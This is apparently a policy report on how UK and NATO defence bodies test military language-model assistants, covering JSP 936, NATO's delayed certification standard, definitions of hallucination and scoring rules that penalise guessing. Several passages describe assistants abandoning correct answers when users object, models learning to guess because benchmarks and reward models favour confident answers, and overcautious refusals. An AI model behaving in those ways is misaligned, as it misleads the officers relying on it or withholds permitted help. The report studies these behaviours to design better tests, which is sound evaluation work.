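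The Army must show that it has met its performance targets, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. The directive contains no figures, but a tester can calculate how much testing a given level of confidence requires. If an assistant answers *n* test questions without an error, the tester can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below *p* once (1 − *p*)^*n* falls below 0.05. Ruling out an error rate of 1% takes 299 correct answers in a row, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. The Army might accept the smaller test for questions about leave and want the larger one for pensions, where a mistake could cost a family much of its income. Either test works only if its questions resemble the ones soldiers will ask, in wording as well as content.

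*Beyond accuracy* (2026) examined 37 UK and EU documents on AI assurance and found that they call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies. Before this review, the study used a language model to sort 1,200 questions to the prime minister by topic, in eight configurations and five unchanged repeats, a design that can reveal inconsistency as well as error.

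Where AI replaces an existing method, a team can aim for performance that is "Globally At Least Equivalent" (paragraph 77), meaning no worse overall than before. If pay clerks answer correctly 94% of the time and the assistant answers correctly 95% of the time, the assistant passes. But different clerks make different mistakes, while a model that misapplies the rule for separated parents may give every separated parent the same wrong answer. An overall comparison would not show this, so the Army would also need targets for particular groups of soldiers.

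The rules on unexpected inputs come closer to testing behavior. A soldier will eventually ask the pay assistant for legal advice about a divorce, or mention thoughts of suicide in a question about sick leave. The Army must decide on an appropriate response, such as a referral to a lawyer or welfare officer, and demonstrate that the assistant gives it. A tester could write 300 such messages, vary how insistent the soldier is, and count how often the assistant makes the referral. That would be a dispositional test, because the assistant could also have tried to answer the question itself. However, the rules miss many hallucinations and much sycophancy, since a model can invent an allowance in reply to an ordinary pay question.

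For ordinary questions, the hazard analysis is more useful. The Army must pass any new hazard to the system's safety process, which turns it into a requirement (paragraph 142), and testers verify that the AI meets its requirements. If the analysts record that the assistant might agree a soldier qualifies for an allowance because the soldier insists, the testers in effect have to check for this. The hazard analysis is compulsory for British teams, unlike CDAO's statements of concern, which work in a similar way but which American teams can skip.

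The British analysts still have to identify the hazard themselves. Paragraph 193 may help, because it recommends that risk analyses include the "reasonably predictable behaviours" of whatever the AI interacts with, in both friendly and hostile settings. Soldiers arguing about their allowances would be one such behavior.

After an update, testers must check for unwanted effects such as catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an old ability while learning a new one. If the vendor hosts the model, the Army first has to find out that an update has happened, and the contract has to provide for that notice. A contract for a truck doesn't need such a clause, but CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points out that the ministry still buys software and AI through a framework built for physical platforms. It also points out that a system that tested well can fail six months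 into use.

Monitoring could catch some of these failures. The team must monitor performance "at an appropriate rate", which it chooses itself. A pay specialist who reviews a sample of answers should recognize an invented rule. A specialist who sees only the final answer can also mark it wrong, but needs the whole conversation to notice sycophancy, where the assistant first gave the right answer and dropped it when the soldier objected.

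### Evidence that a vendor may not supply

The duties on training data and suppliers are much harder to apply to a commercial language model. The ministry must have as much confidence in AI from outside suppliers as in AI it develops itself (paragraph 198). Teams must document where all the training and test data came from (paragraph 202). If a system learned its behavior, they must show that the training algorithm and data requirements together meet the intent of the system's requirements (paragraph 144). As under the American manual, a vendor may refuse to share the information needed to meet these duties.

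The ministry recognized that most developers use other companies' software, and it tells teams to make suppliers argue convincingly that these components have not undermined confidence in the result (paragraph 201). If a small British firm builds the pay assistant on an American company's model, it has to make this argument about a model it can't inspect. Evidence about the model's tendencies is among the easier kinds for the firm to produce, because it requires asking the model questions, not seeing its training data.

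The ministry warns that teams may have to build their own extra assurance capabilities where a supplier's evidence falls short. Outside help may be hard to find. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, found that various factors limit both the supply of AI assurance services and the demand for them.

A British language-model program will probably fail to meet some duties and will have to tailor them and account for the added risk (paragraph 18). Tailoring is better than the Pentagon's exclusion of generative AI, as long as the risk assessor knows which behaviors the missing evidence would have covered.

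### Performance instead of explanation

In paragraph 60, the ministry wrote that effectiveness and performance are what matter for decisions that nobody can explain. It reasoned that teams can still learn the overall level of risk through testing and weigh it against the benefits. Doctors prescribe some drugs on similar grounds, because trials have shown they work even though nobody fully understands how.

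Performance in this argument can include more than accuracy. Paragraph 73 describes AI as reliable when its behavior "meets the intended outcomes within acceptable performance criteria", and a team could make a maximum rate at which the model abandons its answers one of those criteria. But the argument makes the choice of tests more important, because a team that can't explain a model's outputs has little besides its tests to go on. If the tests never include a user who objects, the team won't know how the model handles one.

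The argument also depends on performance in tests predicting performance in service. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, questioned this for AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with tools and memory. They reviewed 240 documented test practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, including that a system's behavior is repeatable and that evidence about it stays current. They concluded that all eight hold less well for agents, so a program can satisfy its test process without good grounds to predict what the fielded system will do.

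An agent that remembers earlier sessions, for example, is a different system a week later, even if nobody has updated it. The British duty to retest applies when someone updates the AI, so gradually accumulating memories might not trigger it, and the team would depend on monitoring to notice a change. Richard and colleagues thought testers could still support narrower claims, such as how an agent performs within a bounded mission or how much its results vary between runs. They excluded generative AI that answers one prompt at a time and retains nothing, so their criticism applies less to a basic pay assistant than to the automated planning that the ministry made a priority in June 2026.

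### Risk ratings and who approves them

Every AI use needs an ethical risk rating, which combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Reliability is one of the ministry's five ethical principles for AI, so a model that invents pay rules poses an ethical risk even if it treats everyone equally.

| Rating | Who approves the project |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |
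| Major | A department-wide body, such as the Investments Approvals Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The part of the ministry that runs the project, which may delegate the decision |

A project can need a minister's approval if its ethical risk is high enough, even when its cost alone would be too low to require it (paragraph 88). This suits language models, because a model can cost little to license and still affect thousands of people. The ministry's AI policy unit gives special attention to projects that use AI in weapons, or in new and contentious ways.

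The weak point is that teams rate residual risk, the risk that remains if the controls are in place and "working as intended". For a language model, the main control is often a person who checks the output. Suppose the Army rates the pay assistant's risk as major without checks and moderate with a clerk reviewing each answer, so it can approve the project itself. If the clerks are approving nearly everything by the second week, the real risk is still close to major, but the department-wide body never considered it. Before lowering the rating, the Army would need to test the clerks along with the assistant, for example by inserting wrong answers and counting how many they catch. Paragraph 122 would support such a test, since it requires teams to involve users in testing.

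### The "aiming point" and the unpublished Part 2

The ministry called the directive an aiming point because many of the tools and frameworks needed for compliance were still in development. The cover note tells teams that can't yet meet a requirement to understand the risk and "plan a route to compliance", but it sets no deadline. This is a sensible way to introduce rules that few projects could meet on the first day, and stricter wording might have encouraged teams to claim compliance they didn't have. However, outsiders can't tell from a "must" in JSP 936 what any particular project has done.

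Part 2 was supposed to supply the missing guidance. The ministry planned to develop it during 2024. In the meantime, it gave staff preliminary versions of a model card template, an ethical risk framework and sets of assurance questions. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024), officials were also preparing guidance on what evidence teams should provide.

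At least some of Part 2 now exists, but the public can't read it. AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*, part of a project with the ministry's research laboratory, identifies it as an ethical risk assessment toolkit and advises readers to ask a contact in the ministry for access. AI Knowledge Tree's *The UK's AI Principles* says the toolkit has an appendix called the Five Question Primer. The ministry left important matters to Part 2, including the framework for identifying new or contentious uses. It is unclear whether any of the questions in Part 2 are about hallucination, sycophancy or refusals. A supplier without a contact in the ministry can learn from Part 1 that a project needs a risk assessment, but not how officials will carry it out.

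### Reports and tools since 2024

Each organization within the ministry has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that it has suitable assurance in place. Each organization must also give the ministry an annual statement backed by auditable evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarized the first statements, from bodies ranging from the Royal Navy to the Oil and Pipeline Agency. It described the ministry's use of responsible AI practices as being at a "formative stage". Over half of the organizations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, while a few were not yet using AI.

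The officers complained mainly about a shortage of qualified people. They also said that the work of turning broad policy into guidance for particular uses was unfinished, and they wanted more consistent contract terms. The UK Ministry of Defence did not discuss language-model behavior in the summary, and the senior officers do not test or certify systems themselves. The staff shortage may limit behavioral testing more than the directive's wording does. A team with no experienced evaluator is unlikely to design a sycophancy test, even though a careful reading of paragraph 170 would support one.

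In June 2026, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow published *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, a structured review of what Part 1 requires. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, they identified eight areas of difficulty, including the adequacy of evidence and argument, human-AI interaction and ethics. They regarded JSP 936 as a foundation for governance that still needs better methods, guidance and organizational skills. The adequacy of evidence and argument is especially relevant to language models, because a team might have thousands of correct answers as evidence and still lack a good argument that its assistant will behave well with a frustrated user.

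The ministry's Defence AI Centre addressed part of the guidance gap in 2026 with its AI Practitioner's Handbook. In *AI and Defence*, the lawyer Tom Whittaker describes the handbook as a set of templates, checklists and process maps organized around a system's life cycle, with assurance repeated throughout. Teams fill in a model card and a system card, which covers the risks of the whole system where it is used. The system card would be a natural place to record how often an assistant gives way to its users, since that depends on the users as well as the model. Whittaker mentions no test for specific language-model behaviors, and he found that the handbook's content on law, ethics and governance was still in development.

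The centre's other project, the AI Model Arena, is a platform where suppliers can test their models on defense tasks. It grew out of Royal Navy work comparing models from several suppliers. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena*, from November 2025, said the platform would assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security, using requirements such as JSP 936. The centre wanted the arena running by March 2026 but does not appear to have confirmed that it opened.

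None of the four categories specifically covers tendencies such as sycophancy, although robustness could include it, as it could in CDAO's toolkit. The omission could matter because the arena filters assistants before the more comprehensive tests. If it ranks them by accuracy, a slightly less accurate but much less sycophantic assistant could be eliminated before anyone tests how it handles an objection.

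According to the letter of June 2026, the UK Ministry of Defence also plans to explore, with the government's AI Security Institute, ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". This could bring in some of the testing expertise that the senior officers found lacking. But a fast test for any task will probably focus on what tasks have in common. It might detect a general habit of agreeing with users, but it is less likely to show how a model responds to a lawful request for help with targeting.

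### The two-year review

The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review of version 1.1 was due by the end of November 2026. As of early December 2026, the ministry does not appear to have published a newer version. It may have reviewed the text without changing it.

Other documents may supersede the directive. In June, the ministry's leaders also promised to develop a legal and ethical framework for AI and a new strategic approach, without explaining how either would relate to JSP 936. Britain has since changed its prime minister, and in October Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, urged the new government to invest in safeguards such as mandatory testing. JSP 936 already makes testing mandatory within the ministry, but teams can tailor its requirements, and the ministry judges its own compliance. A legal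 requirement, or an outside body with the power to check the results, would go further.

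## NATO's AI strategy and its responsible AI certification

NATO sets shared principles for military AI, helps members find places to test their systems and circulates good practice. Each member owns the AI its forces use and decides whether that AI is fit for service. The members have not given NATO the job of acting as an outside check on the British ministry. NATO's AI rules mainly bind its own headquarters, commands and agencies, which it calls the NATO Enterprise. Even for these bodies, the certification standard that was supposed to turn the principles into checks has not appeared in public, almost three years after it was due.

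### The six principles of 2021

NATO's defense ministers endorsed the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out. In it, NATO and its members committed to ensuring that the AI they develop or consider deploying follows six Principles of Responsible Use.

| Principle | What it promises | Testing it mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Development and use within national and international law | None |
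| Responsibility and accountability | Judgment and care, with clear human responsibility | None |
| Explainability and traceability | AI that people can appropriately understand and review | Verification, assessment and validation, by NATO or a member |
| Reliability | "Explicit, well-defined use cases" | Testing and assurance within those use cases, for the system's whole life |
| Governability | Use as intended, and the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves | None by name |
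| Bias mitigation | Proactive steps against unintended bias | None |

The principles apply to every type of AI, so they have covered language models from the start, unlike the American test manual. They are a political commitment, with no penalty for breaking them. NATO called them a "baseline" for members and noted that some members already had their own.

The reliability principle matters most for testing. It calls for testing through "established NATO and/or national certification procedures", so a member can use only its own. It also depends on someone being able to define what a system is for. That is easy for software that finds ships in satellite images, but harder for a language-model assistant. An assistant bought to answer staff's logistics questions may soon be used to summarize patrol reports too, and the principle doesn't specify whether that is a second use case or a misuse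 of the first.

Testing by use case can reveal differences that a single overall score would hide. For example, a model may defer to officers more readily on tactics than on arithmetic. But a tendency such as deference extends across many situations, and a NATO member that tests only its documented uses will learn how the model defers only in those uses.

The governability principle comes closer to addressing behavior. It calls for the ability to "detect and avoid unintended consequences" and to disengage or deactivate systems that show "unintended behaviour". This suits a drone that flies the wrong way, but it works less well for an assistant that endorses an officer's plan to move a 60-ton load over a bridge rated for 40 tons. Few officers will switch off an assistant for agreeing with them. Someone would have to look for this behavior before deployment, which the principle does not require.

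The 2021 strategy also mentions "stress-testing", but only as part of security certification, to protect against actors who try to exploit or sabotage allied AI. This does not cover a friendly colonel who gives the system a wrong figure.

### What the 2024 revision added

NATO leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy in July 2024, but NATO released only a summary of it, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024). Generative AI was the main reason for the revision. In paragraph 1 of the summary, NATO called it "vital" to use such technologies, where applicable, "as soon as possible".

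Paragraph 3 distinguishes narrow AI, which performs specific tasks, from frontier or foundation models, which are "multi-purpose". "Well-defined use cases" are hard to write for multi-purpose models, yet the revision left the six principles unchanged. Paragraph 14 describes the safety concerns from emerging AI as "significant, particularly for military use", but proposes that NATO respond by influencing international norms. The summary discusses disinformation by adversaries at some length but does not mention hallucination, sycophancy or models that refuse lawful tasks.

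One of the revision's desired outcomes, and its main contribution to testing, is to have "key elements" of an alliance-wide landscape for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEV&V). Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need. Verification is difficult for a language model because nobody can specify the right answer to every question in advance.

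Under paragraph 8, this landscape requires NATO to better understand the available services, "skilled testers", AI safety bodies and certification functions. Members and NATO also "need to be able to access and use specialised laboratories, sandboxes and testing facilities". (A sandbox is a closed environment where a system can fail without doing harm.) NATO would then develop a "baseline recommendation of best practices" in testing and certification. Under paragraph 12, test facilities in member countries "need to be able to determine" whether an AI application is safe to use and follows the principles.

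None of this requires anyone to test a particular system. The paragraphs describe abilities that NATO and its members lack or want, but they set no deadline and name no one responsible, and the only product they promise is a recommendation. Breaking Defense called the revision "much more detailed and directive" than the 2021 text, noting that in 2021 national test centers "could" support NATO's ambition, while in 2024 the new landscape "will" use them. That change concerns which laboratories NATO will use, and a member can still field a language model without sending it to any of them.

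NATO's innovation accelerator, DIANA, doubled its network to 182 affiliated test centers in March 2024, according to NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026). DIANA helps start-ups and other innovators develop defense products, so a ministry that licenses a chatbot from a large American company has no particular reason to use it. The one TEV&V campaign that NATO lists in its timeline began in March 2026 at a range for uncrewed systems in Latvia.

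Testing a language model requires a different sort of facility. Testers need access to each version of the model, a private collection of test conversations, and people who can judge the answers. Small members with few evaluators would gain most from sharing these. The alliance could, for example, keep one set of questions and objections, like the one about the bridge, and translate it into its members' languages. This would also be a useful experiment, since a model may well keep its answer when challenged in English but change it in Estonian.

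### A certification standard due in 2023

In October 2022, NATO ministers approved a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to put the principles into practice. Each member country nominates one expert, who may come from government, universities, business or civil society. One of the board's key planned products was a certification standard for responsible AI.

The board first met on February 7, 2023, and began work on the standard, which NATO (2023) said was due by the end of that year. The standard would include quality controls, cover data exploitation as well as AI, and turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances", notably for governability, traceability and reliability. At the time, NATO was piloting AI in cyber defense, climate change and imagery analysis.

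The deadline passed without a published standard. In May 2024 Mimi Nguyen, an adviser at NATO headquarters, still described the board's role as translating the principles into standards, assessments and toolkits. In *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, Nguyen (2024) listed among the main challenges that technology was developing faster than rules and standards. In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence said the certification standard was still under development.

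Two years later, NATO's public record showed no further progress on the standard. Its innovation page, updated on November 30, 2026, lists the start of work on the standard in its timeline but not its completion or release. The page still presents the board as the focal point of NATO's efforts to govern responsible AI. McDermid, an outside commentator, wrote in *Encoded Bias* in 2026 that NATO had yet to develop an overarching standard for monitoring bias mitigation. The standard is most likely still unfinished, though NATO may have issued one internally.

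NATO has not explained the delay. The timing probably contributed, because the board began work ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, with a plan that drew on experience from existing projects. Those projects were soon a poor guide to the AI that members wanted. The board also faces conflicting demands, because its founding document calls for a common baseline of quality controls but forbids "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance".

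### Who would have to comply

If the standard appears, how binding it is will depend on who uses it. NATO stated in the board's founding document that its own bodies "will ensure compliance" once the standard is issued. Until then, the leaders of NATO's AI projects periodically complete self-assessments against the principles. Members "may choose" to use the board's toolkits.

The later Alliance Digital Strategy (NATO, 2026) contains a stronger mechanism. It is advisory for members in their own work but mandatory when they join the shared networks for NATO-led operations. NATO could require a member to meet a standard before connecting an AI system to those networks. However, the strategy's mandatory provisions on AI are mostly about adoption. AI use "shall be promoted and accelerated, with consideration for" the principles.

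| Document | Wording | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy, 2021 | AI "will be subject to testing and assurance" within its use cases | NATO and members, as a political commitment |
| Review board's founding document, 2022 | NATO bodies "will ensure compliance" with the standard | NATO bodies, once the standard exists |
| Same document | Members "may choose" to use the toolkits | Nobody |
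| Revised AI strategy, 2024 | Test facilities "need to be able to" judge safe use | Nobody in particular |
| Alliance Digital Strategy, 2026 | AI "shall be promoted", considering the principles | NATO bodies; members on shared mission networks |

The oldest text in the table contains the firmest commitment to testing. The Digital Strategy's indicators of progress include gains in effectiveness from AI adoption, but none of the listed indicators would show how often an AI system misleads its users. NATO plans to add more indicators.

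The political basis for a common standard has also weakened. ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from an Estonian think tank, argues that the United States has "cast aside many of the concerns" behind NATO's AI strategy in its competition with China. That may be too strong, because CDAO still says publicly that the Pentagon deploys only AI that aligns with its own ethical principles, which closely resemble NATO's. But ICDS is right that European governments can no longer safely assume, as they had, that AI-enabled weapons bought from America will follow the shared principles. A European ministry that buys an American language model therefore has more reason than before to test the model itself.

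### Certifying a model that keeps changing

NATO has said the standard will be a "process standard", which covers how an organization works. It might require a team to write down the risks, run tests, record the results and name a person who accepts them. A product standard would instead set a required result, such as a model giving way to no more than 5% of users' mistaken objections. NATO has not said publicly what the quality controls are, who would issue a certificate or when it would expire.

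A process standard is the better choice for a model whose supplier keeps changing it, because a duty to retest every version stays useful after an update that would put the previous version's certificate in doubt. The weakness is that a project team can follow the process perfectly while the model gets worse. If a supplier updates an assistant every six weeks and the project's leader completes a self-assessment once a year, eight or nine updates will arrive between assessments. One of them could raise the share of correct answers that the assistant abandons from 2% to 40% without any change in the paperwork.

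The standard could close that gap by requiring a contract that guarantees notice of each update, as the British pay assistant would need, and by requiring a rerun of saved tests before users get the new version. Even 300 saved objections are enough to reveal a large change. A version that gives in to 2% of objections should do so about 6 times, and one that gives in to 10% should do so about 30 times.

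The Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-accredited center in Germany, published *The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026) as a guide for commanders. The handbook distinguishes frozen AI, whose parameters stay fixed after development, from adaptive AI, which keeps learning in service. According to the handbook, frozen systems are more predictable and "easier to certify for critical missions", but they can't adjust to new threats.

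A commercial chatbot doesn't fit neatly into either group. Each version may be frozen, but the supplier can replace it overnight without changing the product's name. A military that hosts its own copy can keep the version it tested and get the predictability of frozen AI, but it then misses later improvements, including security fixes. Retesting each update seems better for most staff work, though a frozen copy is easier to justify for a system that supports decisions about targets.

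Even a good process standard would leave each user to set its own thresholds. Two members could hold the same certificate while one accepts an assistant that endorses 2% of false claims and the other accepts 20%. Officers reading each other's summaries at a joint headquarters could not tell from the certificate which threshold applied.

### Advice from NATO-linked bodies

The JAPCC handbook came out in March 2026, and its authors include officers from three countries and an Airbus employee. It goes to NATO commands and defense ministries but carries a disclaimer that it does not represent NATO's opinions or policies, so commanders do not have to follow it. The two AI strategies and the Digital Strategy, by contrast, are official policy.

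Chochtoulas and colleagues want commanders to know enough about AI to question vendors rather than rely on marketing claims. Their section on generative AI explains how developers train a language model to produce fluent text but doesn't cover how that text goes wrong. Elsewhere they warn more generally about biased data, opaque algorithms and too much trust in machine outputs, and they recommend human oversight and rigorous validation.

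The advice on measuring success is sound but comes from classification tasks. A team should decide early whether false alarms or missed signals are worse, and should distrust raw accuracy when what it is looking for is rare.

One of the handbook's examples supports the case for a NATO standard, though it wasn't written for that purpose. The handbook describes a hypothetical real-time translation tool that lets a Polish pilot, a French controller on the ground and an American air battle manager understand each other. If each country certifies only its own systems, the tool could face three different tests or none.

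The authors also doubt that all 32 members will ever pool their data, because of security rules. Those rules are less of an obstacle for tests of behavior, because a question about a bridge and an officer's mistaken objection need not contain anything secret.

NATO's Science and Technology Organization released a study of meaningful human control over military AI in January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026). According to McDermid, a second paper from the organization proposes a systematic way to assess AI systems against the six principles, building on an existing framework for judging how automated systems handle uncertain information. McDermid still sees gaps in measurement, including a trade-off between reducing bias and keeping a model accurate. Neither publication is binding on programs, but the second could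 give the review board a method to adopt.

### No published evaluation of NATO's own models

NATO does not appear to have published an evaluation of any language model that its bodies use, though officials do report on the speed of adoption. At a conference covered by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, the director of Task Force Maven NATO described record-breaking rates of adoption and integration through the Maven Smart System, an AI platform for commanders. A policy adviser at the same event called for a "wartime footing" with adoption rates as a key variable. NATO analysts also use an AI-assisted toolkit to track emerging technologies, but NATO's public description of it includes no error rate.

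NATO probably has assessments that it hasn't published. In 2021 it promised to carry out "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before deploying AI, and the self-assessments apply to its current projects. Many details of a command system have to stay secret, but NATO could publish which behaviors it tests for and how, without releasing the results. Members with few evaluators of their own could then copy the tests.

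## Whether hallucination is an accuracy defect or a model tendency

NATO members that wanted to share a test for hallucination would first have to agree on what to count. Four texts from the second half of 2024 each describe hallucination in different words.

| Source | Wording | What makes an output count |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, operational test manual | "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content" | It departs from its source |
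| CDAO, Generative AI Toolkit (item 3.1.6) | An inaccurate but plausible output | It is false and believable |
| UK Ministry of Defence, JSP 936 (paragraph 37) | "credibly incorrect outputs" | It is false and believable |
| NIST, Generative AI Profile | "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" | It is false and sounds sure |

The public summary of NATO's revised AI strategy, from the same period, does not mention the problem.

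Two teams using different definitions could report different hallucination rates for the same outputs. The table below applies the definitions to four things an assistant might do while summarizing patrol reports or answering a question about a bridge.

| Output | Department of Defense | CDAO and UK | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a mortar position that really exists but that no patrol reported | Yes | No | Yes |
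| Correctly copies a false position from a mistaken report | No | Yes | Yes |
| States a wrong load limit when it has no document to consult | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the same wrong limit but labels it a guess | Unclear | Arguable | No |

NIST's "yes" in the first row comes from a second part of its definition, which includes outputs that diverge from the input.

In that first row, the assistant had no grounds for its claim but happened to be right. A tester who cares only about accuracy would record no error, but one who wants to know what the model does without evidence should count the claim along with the false inventions. The claim also counts as a hallucination under the American definition, which is based on whether the output matches the source, regardless of whether the claim is true.

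The texts also differ on whether hallucination is abnormal. In paragraph 4.1.b.(1) of its manual, the Department of Defense lists hallucinations and data poisoning, which is tampering with the data used to build or test a model, as examples of conditions that may push a system "outside of its expected parameters and quantified bounds". This treats hallucination as a departure from normal operation, so a tester would look for what triggers it. The word seems out of place there because a hallucination is an output and the paragraph is about the operating environment. The passage makes most sense for a system in which one model's fabricated output becomes another component's input.

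NIST calls confabulation "a natural result of the way generative models are designed". A language model predicts the next word from patterns in its training data, and this process produces both true and false sentences. On this account, a model that hallucinates is working normally. But NIST is not entirely consistent, since it suggests in a footnote that organizations could group confabulation with technical risks, or risks "from malfunction".

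The UK Ministry of Defence takes a position between treating hallucination as an accuracy defect and treating it as a model tendency. It introduces its warning about language models by noting that "incorrect behaviours may be more subtle" in systems whose output isn't physical. But the harm it describes is an operator making a poor decision, and its remedies are mostly for the operator.

### The case for counting wrong answers

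If a language model reports a mortar position that doesn't exist, a commander who sends a patrol the long way around it loses the same hour whether the model guessed, misread a report or received the wrong report from the search software. The cause is often difficult to find, especially when a vendor controls the model, so a test office can reasonably decide that only the number of wrong answers matters.

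Engineers can also reduce that number without settling why the model errs. They can retrieve relevant documents for it, make it cite them, and have a person or a second program check the citations. British teams should identify other sources of information when an AI system gives an operator "advice" (paragraph 42), which lets the operator check the advice. Documents and images made with AI must be marked as such (paragraph 40). CDAO's question about how operators will understand the danger of hallucination has a similar purpose. CDAO wrote the toolkit for the leaders of generative AI projects, who can respond with training or an on-screen warning.

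Warnings have a limited effect because they apply equally to every answer. An officer who knows that an assistant is sometimes wrong, but not when, has to check every answer or risk relying on a wrong one.

Retrieval works best when the documents contain the answer. Suppose officers ask an assistant 1,000 questions and its documents answer 900 of them. With good retrieval, it gets 18 of those 900 (2%) wrong. On the other 100 questions, one model invents 10 answers and reports 90 times that it found nothing, while another model invents 80 answers. With the same documents and search software, the first model makes 28 errors in total and the second makes 98, because the second more often invents an answer when the documents don't contain one.

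### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students who guess on hard exam questions. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, so the argument comes largely from within an AI developer.

The first part of the argument is that sorting statements into true and false is a classification problem, so a model will sometimes produce a false statement if nothing in its training data lets it distinguish that statement from a fact. A rule of grammar appears in millions of sentences, but the load limit of a particular bridge may appear in only one, and no pattern connects it to the limits of other bridges. This fits the view of hallucination as an accuracy defect, because the model lacks the information it needs.

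The second part explains why a model that lacks the information answers anyway. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right on each of 1,000 hard questions. Guessing every time would earn 200 points and produce 800 errors on average, while declining every time would earn no points and produce no errors. A developer who keeps whichever version scores higher will keep the one that guesses.

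*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) similarly distinguishes a baseline rate of hallucination, which no developer can remove entirely, from the extra hallucination that incentives produce. It attributes some of this extra hallucination to human ratings. Developers often ask people to compare answers, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their preferences. Because people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, the reward model scores confident answers higher, and the language model learns to give them. Using another language model to grade the answers makes the problem worse.

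The extra hallucination is fully a tendency, because the model could have declined to answer. Developers can also change it. A model that learned to guess because guessing was rewarded should guess less if developers reward it for admitting that it doesn't know.

### Scoring that makes guessing costly

Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. On the remaining 200, one model declines to answer 150 and gets 50 wrong, while the other guesses and gets all 200 wrong. Both have the same accuracy, but subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives the first model 750 and the second 600.

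A tester can set the penalty for an error so that guessing pays only above a chosen level of confidence. Call that level *t*, and let *p* be the chance that an answer is right. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering is better than declining when the expected score, *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), is above zero, where *p* is the model's chance of being right and *t* is the confidence threshold. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. With *t* at 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and a model gains by answering only if it has a better than 75% chance of being right.

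| | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 800 |
| Declined | 150 | 0 |
| Wrong | 50 | 200 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Score if an error costs 1 point (*t* = 50%) | 750 | 600 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points (*t* = 75%) | 650 | 200 |
| Score if an error costs 9 points (*t* = 90%) | 350 | −1,000 |

At the highest penalty, a model that declined every question would score zero and beat the guessing model by 1,000 points. For a task where errors are that harmful, a unit would be better off with no assistant than with the guessing model.

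The choice of *t* is a military judgment that someone on the project team has to make and write down. If a wrong answer about which ammunition is safe to store together does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, *t* should be 90%. For a first search of the regulations, 50% might be enough.

The rule also relies on the model estimating its chance of being right fairly accurately. With a 9-point penalty for wrong answers, a model that estimates a 90% chance on questions where the true figure is 80% will answer when it should decline, losing an average of one point per question (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1). *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes such overconfidence as systematic, so testers should expect it.

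A tester can also use penalties to measure how much of a model's hallucination is guessing. The tester asks the guessing model the same 1,000 questions again, but tells it that an error loses 3 points and declining loses none. Suppose the model now declines 130 of the questions it got wrong and 60 of those it got right. It could have declined the 130 the first time, so those errors were guesses. The model fails to detect the other 70 errors even when it has a reason to be careful, and reducing them will take better documents or a better model. Under this scoring, the model's score rises from 200 to 530, even though it gave up 60 right answers. This is a dispositional test in which only the incentive changes. The tester should run each version several times, since a model's answers can change by chance.

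The test also shows that hallucination can be both a defect and a tendency in the same model. A program office needs a separate number for each. If most of the errors are guesses, changing the instructions may be enough to fix them, while undetected errors may require a different product.

Too much caution also causes problems. An officer who keeps getting "I don't know" may turn to an untested tool. Some staff work also calls for a guess, as when an intelligence analyst wants the model's best estimate of where an enemy unit will be tomorrow. The analyst may find that estimate useful if it is labeled as an estimate. NIST's definition allows for this, because an answer presented as uncertain is not "confidently stated". A tester who scores answers only as right, wrong or declined would need a fourth category for labeled estimates.

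Kalai and colleagues argued that test designers should change the scoring of the benchmarks that already dominate public rankings rather than add more hallucination tests. This argument is persuasive for developers, because one new test that penalizes guessing will do little if dozens of others still reward it. It is less persuasive for a defense ministry that buys a finished model. The ministry needs to know how often the model guesses, and a separate test can measure that even if it has no effect on how the developer trains the next version. A very large buyer such as the Pentagon could both test for guessing and tell vendors that it will subtract points for errors.

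### Testing with things that don't exist

Researchers were still studying the incentive problem in June 2026. *PhantomBench* (2026) links hallucination to training that encourages models to answer when they are uncertain. It also describes as well established that the rarer a concept is in the training data, the more likely a model is to hallucinate about it.

Rare subjects are hard to test because the tester needs to know the right answers, and nobody may have compiled them. *PhantomBench* avoids this problem by asking models about concepts that don't exist. Any description of such a concept is made up, so the tester needs no answer key. The method's usefulness depends on whether models treat invented concepts like real but obscure ones, and *PhantomBench* reports that their behavior on the two is closely aligned.

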